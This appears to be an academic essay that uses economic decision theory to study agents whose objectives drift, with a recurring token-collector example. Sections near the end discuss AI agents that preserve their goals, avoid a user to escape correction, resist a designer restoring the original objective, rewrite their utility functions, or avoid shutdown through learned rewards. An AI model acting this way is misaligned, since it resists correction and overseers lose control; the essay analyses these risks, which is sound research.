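In rational inattention models, an agent makes fewer mistakes when information takes less effort to get. To test this for the collector, suppose a token is behind one of two doors and some berries are behind the other. The collector considers both arrangements equally likely and can put effort into finding out which is real. By symmetry, its default probability for each door is one half at any λ.

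The box is empty, so the token is worth 0 by *u*. It is worth 2 by *w*, and these berries are worth 1 by both. The agent picks the token with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/λ)) if it plans by *u*, and 1/(1 + e^(−1/λ)) if it plans by *w*:

| Price of information (λ) | Chance of picking the token, planning by *u* | Chance of picking the token, planning by *w* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

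Each time the agent picks the token, it loses 1 by the original objective. When information is easier to get, the average loss falls from 0.38 to 0.12 for an agent that plans by *u*, but rises from 0.62 to 0.88 for the collector. If information were so hard to get that neither agent learned anything, both would pick a door at random and lose 0.5 on average. The collector's designer would therefore do best if the collector couldn't tell the doors apart.

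Because the utilities enter through the exponents, the agent becomes more likely to pick whatever its current objective ranks first as λ falls. This counts as avoiding a mistake only if *u* ranks the same thing first. The two objectives can differ in other ways. If the token were worth 0.5 by *w*, the berries would still rank first, and the chance of picking the token would fall from 0.44 to 0.27 as λ fell. This is a smaller improvement than with *u*.

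In smooth problems the result also survives a small change in the objective. Take the worker who came to like email by 0.1 an hour, and suppose the ideal amount of email varies from day to day, so that the worker has to pay attention to find it. If λ is smaller than the variance of the ideal amount, the average loss by the original objective is

½(λ + 0.1²)

When λ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, this loss falls from 0.255 to 0.055. The worker keeps almost the whole benefit of easier attention, losing only 0.005 from liking email. Easier thinking does real damage when the options are distinct and *w* ranks the wrong one highest.

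A tester can look for this by giving an agent more time or better information and measuring its performance by *u*. If performance falls, the agent may be aiming at something other than *u*. False beliefs or a plan that stops short of the box could also explain the fall, so the tester has to rule those out first.

### Where reconsidering leads

Stickiness models usually imply that behavior moves back toward the original optimum once the agent reconsiders, because each correction moves the agent toward whatever maximizes *u*. If *w* replaces *u*, the same corrections take the agent to the optimum of *w*.

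Suppose a household settled long ago on spending $100 a week on eating out, which was the best amount under its original objective, *u*. It has since grown fonder of restaurants, and the best amount under its new objective, *w*, is $120. It keeps spending $100 until something unfamiliar happens and makes it reconsider. With the numbers that Ilut and Valchev fitted to data, a household's first bout of thinking moves it 38% of the way to its new conclusion, or to about $107.50 on average. That change takes its spending away from the $100 that is still best under *u*.

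If the household had been spending $150, the same amount of thought would have led it to spend about $139, which is better by both objectives. Whether reconsidering helps by *u* depends on how bad the old decision was compared with the one that *w* recommends.

In Ilut and Valchev's model, uncertainty triggers deliberation. This trigger doesn't involve the objective, so it carries over unchanged to an agent whose goals can move, which matters for anyone trying to influence one. Ilut and Valchev warn policy makers not to treat people's habits as fixed, because a new policy can itself make people uncertain enough to deliberate and largely abandon the habits it depended on. If people's objective has moved, the policy may also end habits that served the old one.

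We can tell inertia from a changed objective by observing where a household's behavior settles after it reconsiders repeatedly with good information. A household that was merely stuck should end up near the original optimum, while one whose objective has moved will settle elsewhere and stay there.

### Free information

In 1967, I. J. Good proved that free information can't make an agent that maximizes expected utility worse off on average. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates this with a race between two horses that are equally likely to win. A correct bet wins $1 and a wrong one loses $2, so without more information it is best not to bet. But one horse has a 3/4 chance of winning if it rains, and the other has a 3/4 chance if the sun shines. Anyone who hears an accurate weather report first can bet on the likelier winner, for an expected gain of 3/4 × $1 − 1/4 × $2 = $0.25.

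The general result is

average of (best expected utility after learning) ≥ best expected utility without learning

where the average covers everything the agent might learn. It holds because an agent that has learned something can still do what it would have done otherwise, and will do something else only if that now looks better. "Better" has to mean the same thing before and after. Neth states this assumption openly, and sets aside cases in which learning changes the utility function.

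Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the box is full. Under *u*, the token is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 on average, so the agent should take the berries, which are worth 2. If someone tells it for free whether the box is full, it can choose the token when the box is full and the berries otherwise. This is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.7 on average, so the information is worth 2.7 − 2 = 0.7.

Suppose the agent can find out whether the box is empty only by trying a free token, and the trial gives it a lasting liking of 3 for tokens. It will then choose the token whatever it learns. That choice is worth 0.9 by the original objective, so the free trial has made the agent 1.1 worse off. The agent gets 3.9 by its new objective and has no regrets. If the trial had added a liking of only 1, the agent would still have chosen the berries on finding the box empty, and the information would have kept its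 full value of 0.7.

*The Value of Knowledge* identifies a related assumption in Good's proof, that performing the experiment doesn't itself affect anything relevant. Trying the token breaks this kind of assumption because it changes the agent. Neth adds that the proof requires agents to be certain they will respond to the evidence correctly. Someone who thinks a smooth-talking stranger might mislead them can be right to refuse free advice. Good later showed that his argument doesn't work when one person decides whether *someone else* should learn more before choosing. An agent that expects its objective to change is in much the same position, since its later self will choose by different standards.

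Learning about one's own values doesn't always have this problem. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the theorem to agents that refine their values before they choose. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and at first think that however they divide it, one gains only what the other loses. On reflection, the arborist realizes she wants the seeds and the baker realizes he wants the rind, so both can gain.

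Their theorem applies to clarifying commitments that an agent already has, which they distinguish from experiences that transform the agent. One difference is whether the agent can predict which way its values will move. Suppose it rates an option at 1 and the alternative at 2, and reflection is equally likely to change the 1 to 3 or to −1. Reflecting is then worth 0.5, because the agent will get 3 half the time and 2 from the alternative otherwise, for an average of 2.5 instead of 2. But if the agent knows that an experience will raise the rating to 3 whatever the facts are, its present rating differs from the one it expects to have. After the experience, it will choose the option worth 1 by its present objective over the one worth 2, and so lose 1 by that objective.

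Growing to like tokens through repeated fetching seems closer to the second case. An agent that foresees this might turn down a free sample but willingly read a report containing the same information. This would be good evidence that it is avoiding the experience rather than the information.

### Plans and changing tastes

Economists have studied agents that change their minds since Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). Strotz assumed that people know exactly what will happen and can reconsider their plans at any time. He concluded that they will follow any plan they choose only if they discount the future at a constant rate.

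Suppose someone can have 10 units of utility tomorrow or 15 the day after. They give full weight to today, a weight of 0.5 to tomorrow and 0.4 to the day after. Today they prefer to wait, since 0.4 × 15 = 6 is more than 0.5 × 10 = 5. But tomorrow the 10 units will be available at once and the 15 a day later, so they will compare 10 with 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 and take the 10. If each day of delay instead multiplied the weight by 0.8, they would prefer to wait both times, by 9.6 to 8 today and by 12 to 10 tomorrow.

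Strotz's result also assumes that the pleasure of an event can depend on the date when it happens, but not on the date when the person makes the plan. For example, champagne may be worth more on September 26 because it is the person's birthday. The collector violates this assumption. In round 1, it values a token in round 50 at 0 in itself, but in round 50 it values that token at 9.

Constant discounting is then not enough. If overnight the person who multiplies by 0.8 comes to value the smaller reward at 13, they will take it tomorrow, because 13 is more than 12.

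In *Rationality in Economics*, Hammond illustrates the effect of changing tastes with a choice in two stages. A teenager first chooses whether to start smoking and, if they start, later chooses whether to stop. At the outset, they would most like to smoke for a few years and then stop, and would least like to smoke for life. But once they have started, they will prefer to continue.

Suppose the original objective assigns 3 to smoking for a few years and then stopping, 2 to never starting, and 0 to smoking for life. A *naive* agent starts, intending to stop, but never does and gets 0. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it won't stop, so it never starts and gets 2. An agent that can bind itself to stop gets 3, and should be willing to give up as much as 1 for that ability. In Hammond's other example, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering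 toward them.

Strotz calls the sophisticated agent's approach *consistent planning* and the other approach *precommitment*. His examples of precommitment include savings clubs with poor returns and his own decision to spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine. He thinks people don't precommit more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will even pay to keep their options open. A learned agent that can't tell how its objective will change has the same reason to be cautious about precommitting.

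Consistent planning still works for an agent whose objective moves, but only if the agent can predict its later choices. Even then, it gets the best plan that its later self will carry out, which may be much worse by *u* than the best plan overall. The sign to look for is that the agent ends up with a different outcome when it chooses in stages than when it makes one binding choice among the same outcomes. The teenager would pick smoking for a few years if offered all three outcomes at once, but would end up with one of the other two if offered the choice in stages. Hammond notes that ordinary models of rational choice rule this out, because they assume that only the available outcomes matter.

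Strotz also considered an agent like the collector in a footnote. He described a person who saves for a planned purchase but keeps postponing it, which can happen if they care more about the near future than about the present. He thought true misers were different because money had become "an object of desire per se" for them. A binding commitment to buy on a certain date would help the first person, who still intends to spend the money, but a miser has no such intention and would refuse it.

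### Whether an agent would prevent the change

Just as the sophisticated agent may decline to smoke because smoking would change its tastes, an agent that foresaw that it would come to like tokens might avoid them. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently intelligent systems will generally try to preserve their goals, because a future self with the same goal is more likely to achieve it.

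*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when this argument holds by comparing three agents that can change their own utility functions. The *realistic* agent predicts what its future self will do and judges the results by its current utility function. The *ignorant* agent also uses its current utility function, but plans as if its future choices would follow its current policy. The *hedonistic* agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then.

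Suppose that fetching tokens for a while will give an agent a lasting liking of 3 for them. There is a 10% chance that the box will then be empty for the next 100 rounds, and the agent will know if it is. Ignoring discounting, the three agents expect the following in an average round:

| Agent | Without the liking | With the liking | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3 | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1 | Pays up to 20 in all to prevent it |
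| Ignorant | 8.3 | 8.3 | Doesn't care |
| Hedonistic | 8.3 | 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 3 = 11.1 | Welcomes it |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy makes only changes that are harmless by its original utility function. Their example is a chess program that discovers a command that sets its utility to the maximum, whatever happens on the board. The hedonistic version uses the command, but the realistic version doesn't, because a future self that was satisfied with any result would win fewer games.

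An agent will protect its objective only if it knows that the objective can change and what would change it, predicts how its later choices would differ, and judges those choices by its current objective. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that many common learners don't meet these conditions. Model-free agents, which rely on stored values without a model of the world, don't evaluate future scenarios by their current utility function. Off-policy agents such as Q-learning don't predict how changes to themselves will affect their behavior. A change to the objective might also score well under a learned reward function.

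Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. This assumption is reasonable for a command that rewrites a utility function, but a liking that grows slowly with practice is much harder to foresee. People are often bad at predicting changes in their own tastes, as they were in a 1995 study by Loewenstein and Adler that *Preference Discovery* cites.

Even an agent with perfect foresight may find no good moment to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes problems in which each choice seems fine but the series serves the person badly. Suppose each token adds 0.01 to the agent's liking for tokens. While the box is full, an agent that skips one token gets berries worth 2 instead of a token worth 9, and the only benefit is that its liking grows one round later. To stop, it would need a policy covering many rounds,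 such as fetching no more than 150 tokens.

Protecting an objective isn't always good for the designer. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that should gather diamonds but starts with a reward function that mistakenly favors rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. An agent that considers how the correction would change its later choices avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that ignores this effect doesn't try to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and gathers diamonds.

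A realistic agent protects *u* until its objective drifts to *w*. By the same reasoning, it then protects *w* and will resist a designer who tries to restore *u*. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) suggests that an AI could even rewrite its utility function so that its future self does what its current self wants. If an agent gives something up to avoid an experience or to lock in its later choices, that is a sign that it expects its objective to change, but not that it is protecting its original objective.

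### When slow change can be ignored

An economist could object that tastes usually change slowly, so a model can treat *w* as fixed. How long that assumption is reasonable depends on the economic result.

Suppose the token's intrinsic value rises by 0.01 a round. This hardly matters during a single decision, so the logit formula and the prediction about stakes hold almost exactly with the current *w*. A plan for the next ten rounds is also fairly reliable unless two options are nearly tied.

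Results that need *w* to agree with *u* depend on how far the objective has moved in total. If the box is empty and the berries are worth 2, the agent keeps choosing berries for the first 200 rounds. When the options are distinct, the safe horizon is

(advantage of the best option over the means, by *u*) / (drift per round)

This horizon is 2/0.01 = 200 rounds here, but it would be only 0.1/0.01 = 10 if the berries were worth 0.1. Within it, the agent has no reason to revise its plans even though its tastes are changing, so its plans resemble those that *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls "effectively consistent".

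As in the three-state problem, the harm then arrives suddenly. Measured by *u*, this agent loses nothing for 200 rounds and then loses 2 a round. The worker's losses start earlier but build up gradually. If the worker's liking for email grows by 0.01 a day, the total loss is about 0.02 after 10 days and about 17 after 100.

Drift can also be uneven. If developers freeze a network's weights between training runs, the weights stay fixed until the next run, when they may change a lot. A safe horizon for such a system should be measured in training updates as well as days.

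The objection is strongest once the drift has stopped. The agent then has a fixed objective again, free information is valuable to it, and it follows its own plans if it discounts at a constant rate. But that objective is *w*, and its stability doesn't bring it closer to *u*. Someone who first encounters the agent at this point can use all the standard results to predict its behavior, but can't assume that more information or more thought will make it serve its original purpose.

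| Result | Where the objective enters | Does it hold when the objective has moved? | Observable sign of a moved objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices follow the logit formula | In the exponents | Yes, with *w* | The agent switches when the alternative beats *w*(token) |
| Higher stakes lead to more thought | In what the agent gains by choosing better | Yes, if *w* measures the stakes | It studies where tokens are but not whether berries are now better |
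| Cheaper thinking reduces mistakes | In which option counts as best | Only if *w* and *u* rank the same option first, or nearly agree in a smooth problem | Performance by *u* falls when thinking gets cheaper |
| Reconsidering restores the original optimum | In the target of the new plan | No, behavior moves to the optimum of *w* | Behavior settles away from the old optimum |
| Free information never hurts on average | In choices before and after learning | Yes, unless getting the information changes the objective enough to alter a choice | The agent refuses a free sample but accepts a report |
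| People who discount at a constant rate follow their plans | In judging the same future event at different dates | Not while the objective is moving | A binding choice and a choice in stages end differently |
| Agents protect their objectives | In judging the future by the current objective | Yes for agents that foresee the change, but they then protect *w* | The agent resists attempts to restore *u* |

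## Inferring objectives and measuring losses when the objective may have moved

Checking which results carry over is easier when both *u* and *w* are known. Anyone studying a real person or a trained network must infer them from behavior, and a choice can depend on what the agent wants, what it knows and how hard it is for the agent to learn more. If a shopper sometimes picks one brand and sometimes another, they may like both about equally, or they may have trouble telling which is better. Block and Marschak raised this problem in 1960. Caplin (2016) argues in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that economists need richer data than ordinary choices to solve it.

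### What choices reveal about attention

*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) uses data on how often a person takes each action in each state of the world. The experimenter knows the true state, but the person has to find out. In one experiment, people saw 100 red and blue balls and won money for correctly saying whether 49 or 51 were red. They had no time limit, so they could count the balls if they thought it worth the effort.

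Such data show roughly what a person had learned before choosing. Suppose the two states are equally likely and someone answers correctly 70% of the time in each. When they answer "49", they have a 70% chance of being right.

Caplin and Dean's first condition is *no improving action switches*. A person shouldn't be able to gain by replacing one action with another every time they take it. Suppose a correct "49" pays 10 and a correct "51" pays 30. The person with 70% accuracy earns 7 on average when answering "49", but would earn 0.3 × 30 = 9 by answering "51". The effort of paying attention can't explain this mistake, because the switch requires no further information.

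The other condition, *no improving attention cycles*, compares choices across different problems. In one of Caplin and Dean's examples, a correct answer pays 10 in one state and 20 in the other, and the person is right two-thirds of the time. In a second problem, a correct answer pays 10 in either state, and the person is right three-quarters of the time. They earn 10 and 7.5 on average, or 17.5 in total. If they swapped the two levels of attention, they would earn 11.25 and 6.67, or about 17.9 in total. The total cost of attention would be the same, so no cost of attention can explain their choices.

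Caplin and Dean prove that choices meet both conditions exactly when some cost of attention would make those choices optimal. The cost can take any form, so the test covers the entropy cost in rational inattention models as well as fixed limits on attention and step-by-step search.

In the experiment with the balls, accuracy rose from 62% to 77% as the reward rose from $2 to $30. Only one of the 46 participants significantly violated the first condition, and 83% showed no significant violation of the second. Being right 15 percentage points more often is worth $4.50 when the reward is $30, where people made the effort, and $0.30 when it is $2, where they didn't. If we treat the averages as one person's choices, the extra attention costs roughly between $0.30 and $4.50.

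Another experiment tested whether randomly fluctuating tastes could explain such choices. People chose between a safe option that paid 23 and one that paid 21 in one state and 25 in the other. Caplin and Dean then added an option that paid 40 in the first state and nothing in the second. In the second state, the share of choices going to the option that paid 25 rose from 23% to 39%. Random tastes alone can't produce this increase, because a new option can only draw choices away from the old ones. The new option made it worthwhile to find out the state, and people who did so learned when to take the option that paid 25.

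### When the analyst supplies the wrong objective

Both conditions involve utilities. For most of their paper, Caplin and Dean assume the analyst knows these utilities. Caplin notes that in many applications it is simpler to assume economists have already recovered utility from ordinary choices. If those choices are old, the analyst may use *u* for an agent that now acts on *w*.

In the earlier example of the two doors, the box is empty, and under *u* the berries are worth 1 and the token 0. The agent now values the token at 0.5, and its price of information, λ, is 0.5. By the logit formula, it picks the berries 73% of the time, compared with 88% if it still planned by *u*. An analyst who assumes *u* can explain the 73% only by setting λ at 1, and so mistakes a moved goal for a λ twice as high as the real one.

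The mistake can be more extreme. Suppose the box is full half the time and, under *u*, a token is worth 4.5 on average and the berries are worth 2. Looking first would raise the average to 5.5, because the agent could take the berries whenever the box was empty. An agent with a liking of 3 for tokens always takes the token and doesn't look, even if looking costs nothing. Its choices pass the test with *u*, and the analyst concludes that looking costs at least 1. The analyst could discover the mistake by showing the agent that the box is empty and seeing that it still takes the token.

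The test can detect a moved goal if the agent's choices are bad enough when judged by *u*. If the box is full only 10% of the time, a token is worth 0.9 on average. An agent that always takes the token violates the first condition, because it would gain 1.1 by always taking the berries instead. A false belief that the box is usually full would produce the same violation, so the analyst must check that the agent knows the odds.

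The second condition can reveal a smaller change. In the two-door example, suppose we replace the token with an empty plate and the berries with a smaller portion worth 0.8. Less is at stake by *u* than before, so the agent should be no more accurate. But if the agent now values tokens at 0.5, more is at stake by *w*, and its accuracy rises from 73% to 83%. Offering more berries while keeping the token wouldn't reveal the change, because the agent would become more accurate under either objective.

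Caplin and Dean also extend their test to cases in which the analyst doesn't know the utility function. Choices then pass if at least one utility function and one set of prior beliefs fit them. The test still rules out some behavior. Suppose the left box contains cake on some days and toast on others, the middle box contains the other item, and the right box always contains cake. Someone always works out which of the first two boxes has the cake and takes that one. They could have got cake from the right box without working anything out, so working it out must take no effort. When the right box is removed, the same person takes the left box every day and often gets toast. Neither a preference for cake nor a preference for toast fits both patterns.

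A collector with a settled objective would pass this version of the test, and the utilities that fit its choices would be those of *w*. The analyst could then compare them with *u*. But if the objective moved while the analyst was gathering the data, the choices might fit no single utility function.

### A network that seems to find learning costly

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, apply these conditions to a neural network that estimates the chance of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss function, which penalizes wrong answers. The researchers vary how heavily the loss function counts errors on X-rays that show pneumonia, using weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99.

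The first condition was that the network's answers be the best possible given what it had learned. With a weight of 0.9, a network whose evidence implies a 10% chance of pneumonia should report 50%, because underestimating a real case carries a large penalty. The network's answers closely followed this pattern, so it met the condition.

Training with a weight of 0.7 gave the best results as measured by all three loss functions. If the network learned whatever would reduce its loss most, training with each function should have given the best results by that function's measure, so Caplin and colleagues reject this account. But swapping what the network learned under the different loss functions wouldn't have reduced the total loss, so the results are consistent with a hidden cost of learning. They call this cost a *pseudo-cost* because it needn't correspond to computing time or any other real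 expense.

The evidence for a hidden loss is limited. Training with a weight of 0.7 improved the result by only about 0.4%, as measured by the loss function with a weight of 0.99. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their data, the second condition held exactly in only 53% of the samples.

Caplin and colleagues consider it an advantage that they know the network's loss function, whereas researchers have to infer a person's utility. But the loss function used in training doesn't establish what an agent will pursue later. This hardly matters for the X-ray network, whose test images came from the same population as its training images, but it matters more for agents like the key collectors, which met a different mix of keys and chests after training.

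The first condition helps here, because a pseudo-cost depends on what the network learns, not on what it then does. A network that favored high estimates for their own sake would report higher estimates than its evidence and loss function justified. Caplin and colleagues mention another approach, by Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, which treats an algorithm's utility as unknown. That would suit an agent whose objective may have moved.

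### Finding the deliberate choices

Economists can also try to set aside the choices people make without thinking. Cerigioni's *Dual Decision Processes* (2019) models a person who repeats an old choice whenever the situation is similar enough to an earlier one. Otherwise the person thinks and picks the option they like best. The analyst knows how similar any two situations are, but not how similar they must be for this person to choose without thinking.

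We can turn one of Cerigioni's numerical examples into a series of lunches. On Monday, a diner chooses stew from a menu of four dishes. Tuesday's menu adds two dishes, including curry, her favorite. The two menus share four of six dishes, a similarity of 0.67. This is above her threshold of 0.55, so she orders stew again without thinking. Wednesday's menu includes both stew and curry, but its similarity to the earlier menus is at most 0.43, so she thinks about her choice and orders curry.

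Her choices on Tuesday and Wednesday contradict each other if both express her preferences. Cerigioni's method starts with the dishes she ordered for the first time. Those orders can't be repetitions, so Monday's stew and Wednesday's curry were deliberate. Any choice in a less familiar situation than a deliberate one must be deliberate too. When choices contradict each other, at least one must be automatic, and the analyst takes it to be the one made in the most familiar situation, which here is Tuesday's. The analyst can then conclude that she prefers curry and that her threshold is between 0.43 and 0.67.

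If the diner's objective has moved, this method recovers *w*, what she wants now when she thinks about it. It may also discard the evidence for *u*, because an automatic choice can preserve a decision she originally made to serve *u*. An analyst who wants to recover *u* should therefore record when she made each deliberate choice and rely on the earliest ones.

The method also assumes that preferences never change, so it can mistake a change in preference for a habit. Suppose the diner deliberately chose stew over curry in January but has since come to prefer curry. In June she deliberately orders curry, which she has had before, from a slightly more familiar menu. The two choices contradict each other if her preferences are fixed, so the method labels the June choice automatic.

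If she had ordered curry for the first time in June, the method would have to treat both choices as deliberate, and no fixed preference could explain them. So two first-time choices that contradict each other are better evidence of a moved objective than other contradictions are.

### Turning another person's means into an end

An AI system that uses people's choices to learn what they want can make a similar mistake. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant observes her. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream.

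Developers often learn a reward function from comparisons between short clips, as in the arcade-game experiments. The learning method assumes that people compare the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues assume that people also consider what will happen next, and so judge each clip by

rewards along the way + value of the state where the clip ends

Suppose two clips start in the same state and last one step, with one ending in state s and the other in state s′. The reward at the start is the same for both and cancels out. The person therefore prefers the first clip with probability

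σ(V(s) − V(s′))

where V is the value of a state and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The learning method assumes that this probability is

σ(r̂(s) − r̂(s′))

where r̂ is the reward it is trying to learn. With unlimited data, it finds an r̂ that makes the two probabilities equal, so the difference in learned reward between s and s′ equals their difference in value. If a chain of such comparisons connects every state to every other, then for all states

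r̂ = V + a constant

The paper's Theorem 2 shows that the learned reward ranks policies exactly as if value were reward. More data can't correct the error, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

In the token example, a person who knows the box is full values the token at 9 and the berries at 2. They prefer the clip that ends with the token 99.9% of the time, so the method assigns the token a reward 7 higher than that of the berries, when it is actually 2 lower. The person has planned by *u* throughout and will stop wanting tokens on hearing that the box is empty. But an agent that maximizes the learned reward will keep fetching them, because the observer has treated the person's means as an end.

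Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state problem, in which an agent could stay forever at a costly step just before the prize. If M is the prize and ε is the chance of leaving the common state at each attempt, an agent with the learned reward stays at the costly step whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

With ε at 1/100, any prize above about 1.01 is enough, while with ε at 1/2, the prize must be above 2.33. The paper's result for slight conflation needed a large prize and a small ε. Here the learned reward is pure value, so the worst possible outcome occurs under much milder conditions.

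Longer clips show more of the actual rewards, so the method learns a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues say that this still leads to severe misalignment. They also suggest that the error could make an agent avoid shutdown, even if people want it to shut down. People would value steps toward shutdown, so the agent would learn to treat those steps as rewarding. It could then collect more reward by staying on and repeating them.

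The harm depends on how people actually make these comparisons. Marklund and colleagues discuss work by Knox and colleagues on learned rewards that measure how much worse an action is than the best one available. An agent that maximizes such a reward still behaves optimally if the measure is exact, but agents did poorly in experiments where it was approximate.

To separate reward from value, a learning method needs some comparisons in which the person knows that the means no longer leads to the end. A person who knows the box is empty would usually choose the berries over the token, and that choice would show that the token has no reward of its own.

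### Which objective should measure the loss

Stickiness models measure the harm from inertia by how much *u* an agent loses when it acts on an old decision. When *u* and *w* differ, the measured loss depends on which one the economist uses. For the household that has grown fonder of restaurants, the best weekly spending on eating out is $100 by *u* and $120 by *w*. If it still spends $100 out of habit, its inertia causes a loss only when measured by *w*.

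Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a criterion for judging welfare when choices conflict, without trying to find the person's true utility. A person *unambiguously chooses* x over y if they never choose y when x is available. If they sometimes choose one and sometimes the other, the criterion doesn't rank the two. Bernheim and Rangel show that these rankings never form a cycle, and that any criterion that distinguishes more finely between options must sometimes overrule a choice.

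Suppose the household is spending $150, and we count its choices from both before and after its tastes changed. Cutting back to $120 is better by both objectives. Cutting back further to $100 is better by *u* but worse by *w*, so the criterion doesn't determine whether the household should do it. The criterion gives clear guidance only outside the range from $100 to $120. The further the objective has moved, the wider this range becomes.

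Bernheim and Rangel let economists narrow such a range by excluding some choices, but ask them to justify the exclusion. Excluding the later choices leaves *u* as the standard, and excluding the earlier ones leaves *w*. They discuss a similar dispute about people who don't follow their plans. Some economists trust the plan because the person made it away from temptation, and others trust the later choice because people fully appreciate a reward only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices alone can't settle the dispute.

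They do suggest drawing the line by asking whether a condition would still matter if someone else made the decision. Hunger would, because a meal is better for a hungry person whoever orders it, but an arbitrary number that influences a choice wouldn't. If the household now enjoys restaurants more, that change is like hunger, and $120 is now the right amount for it. If it wants to go out more but enjoys it no more than before, the case for judging by *u* is stronger.

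With an AI system, the designer's objective is a separate standard. It may differ from *u* because the reward function used in training may already be wrong. Suppose a developer trains an agent on the reward that the learning method inferred from a person's choices, in which a token is worth 7 more than berries. That reward is the agent's *u*. The agent's objective never moves, and the agent does well by both *u* and *w* when it fetches tokens while the box is empty. But the designer still wants prizes or berries.

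With an empty box, a round spent fetching a token instead of berries has these effects:

| Agent | By *u* | By *w* | By the designer's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine-follower | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Collector whose objective has moved | −2 | +7 | −2 |
| Agent trained on the wrongly inferred reward | +7 | +7 | −2 |

Comparing *w* with *u* would reveal the collector's problem but not the wrongly trained agent's. To find the agent's problem, somebody has to judge the results by what the designer wanted.

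Whether inertia should be reduced also depends on whether we judge by the designer's objective or the agent's. Suppose an agent has come to value tokens at 9 but still picks berries out of habit. Measured by its current objective, *w*, it loses 7 a round through inertia, so an economist using that measure would encourage it to reconsider. If it did, it would start fetching tokens, and the designer would lose 2 a round.
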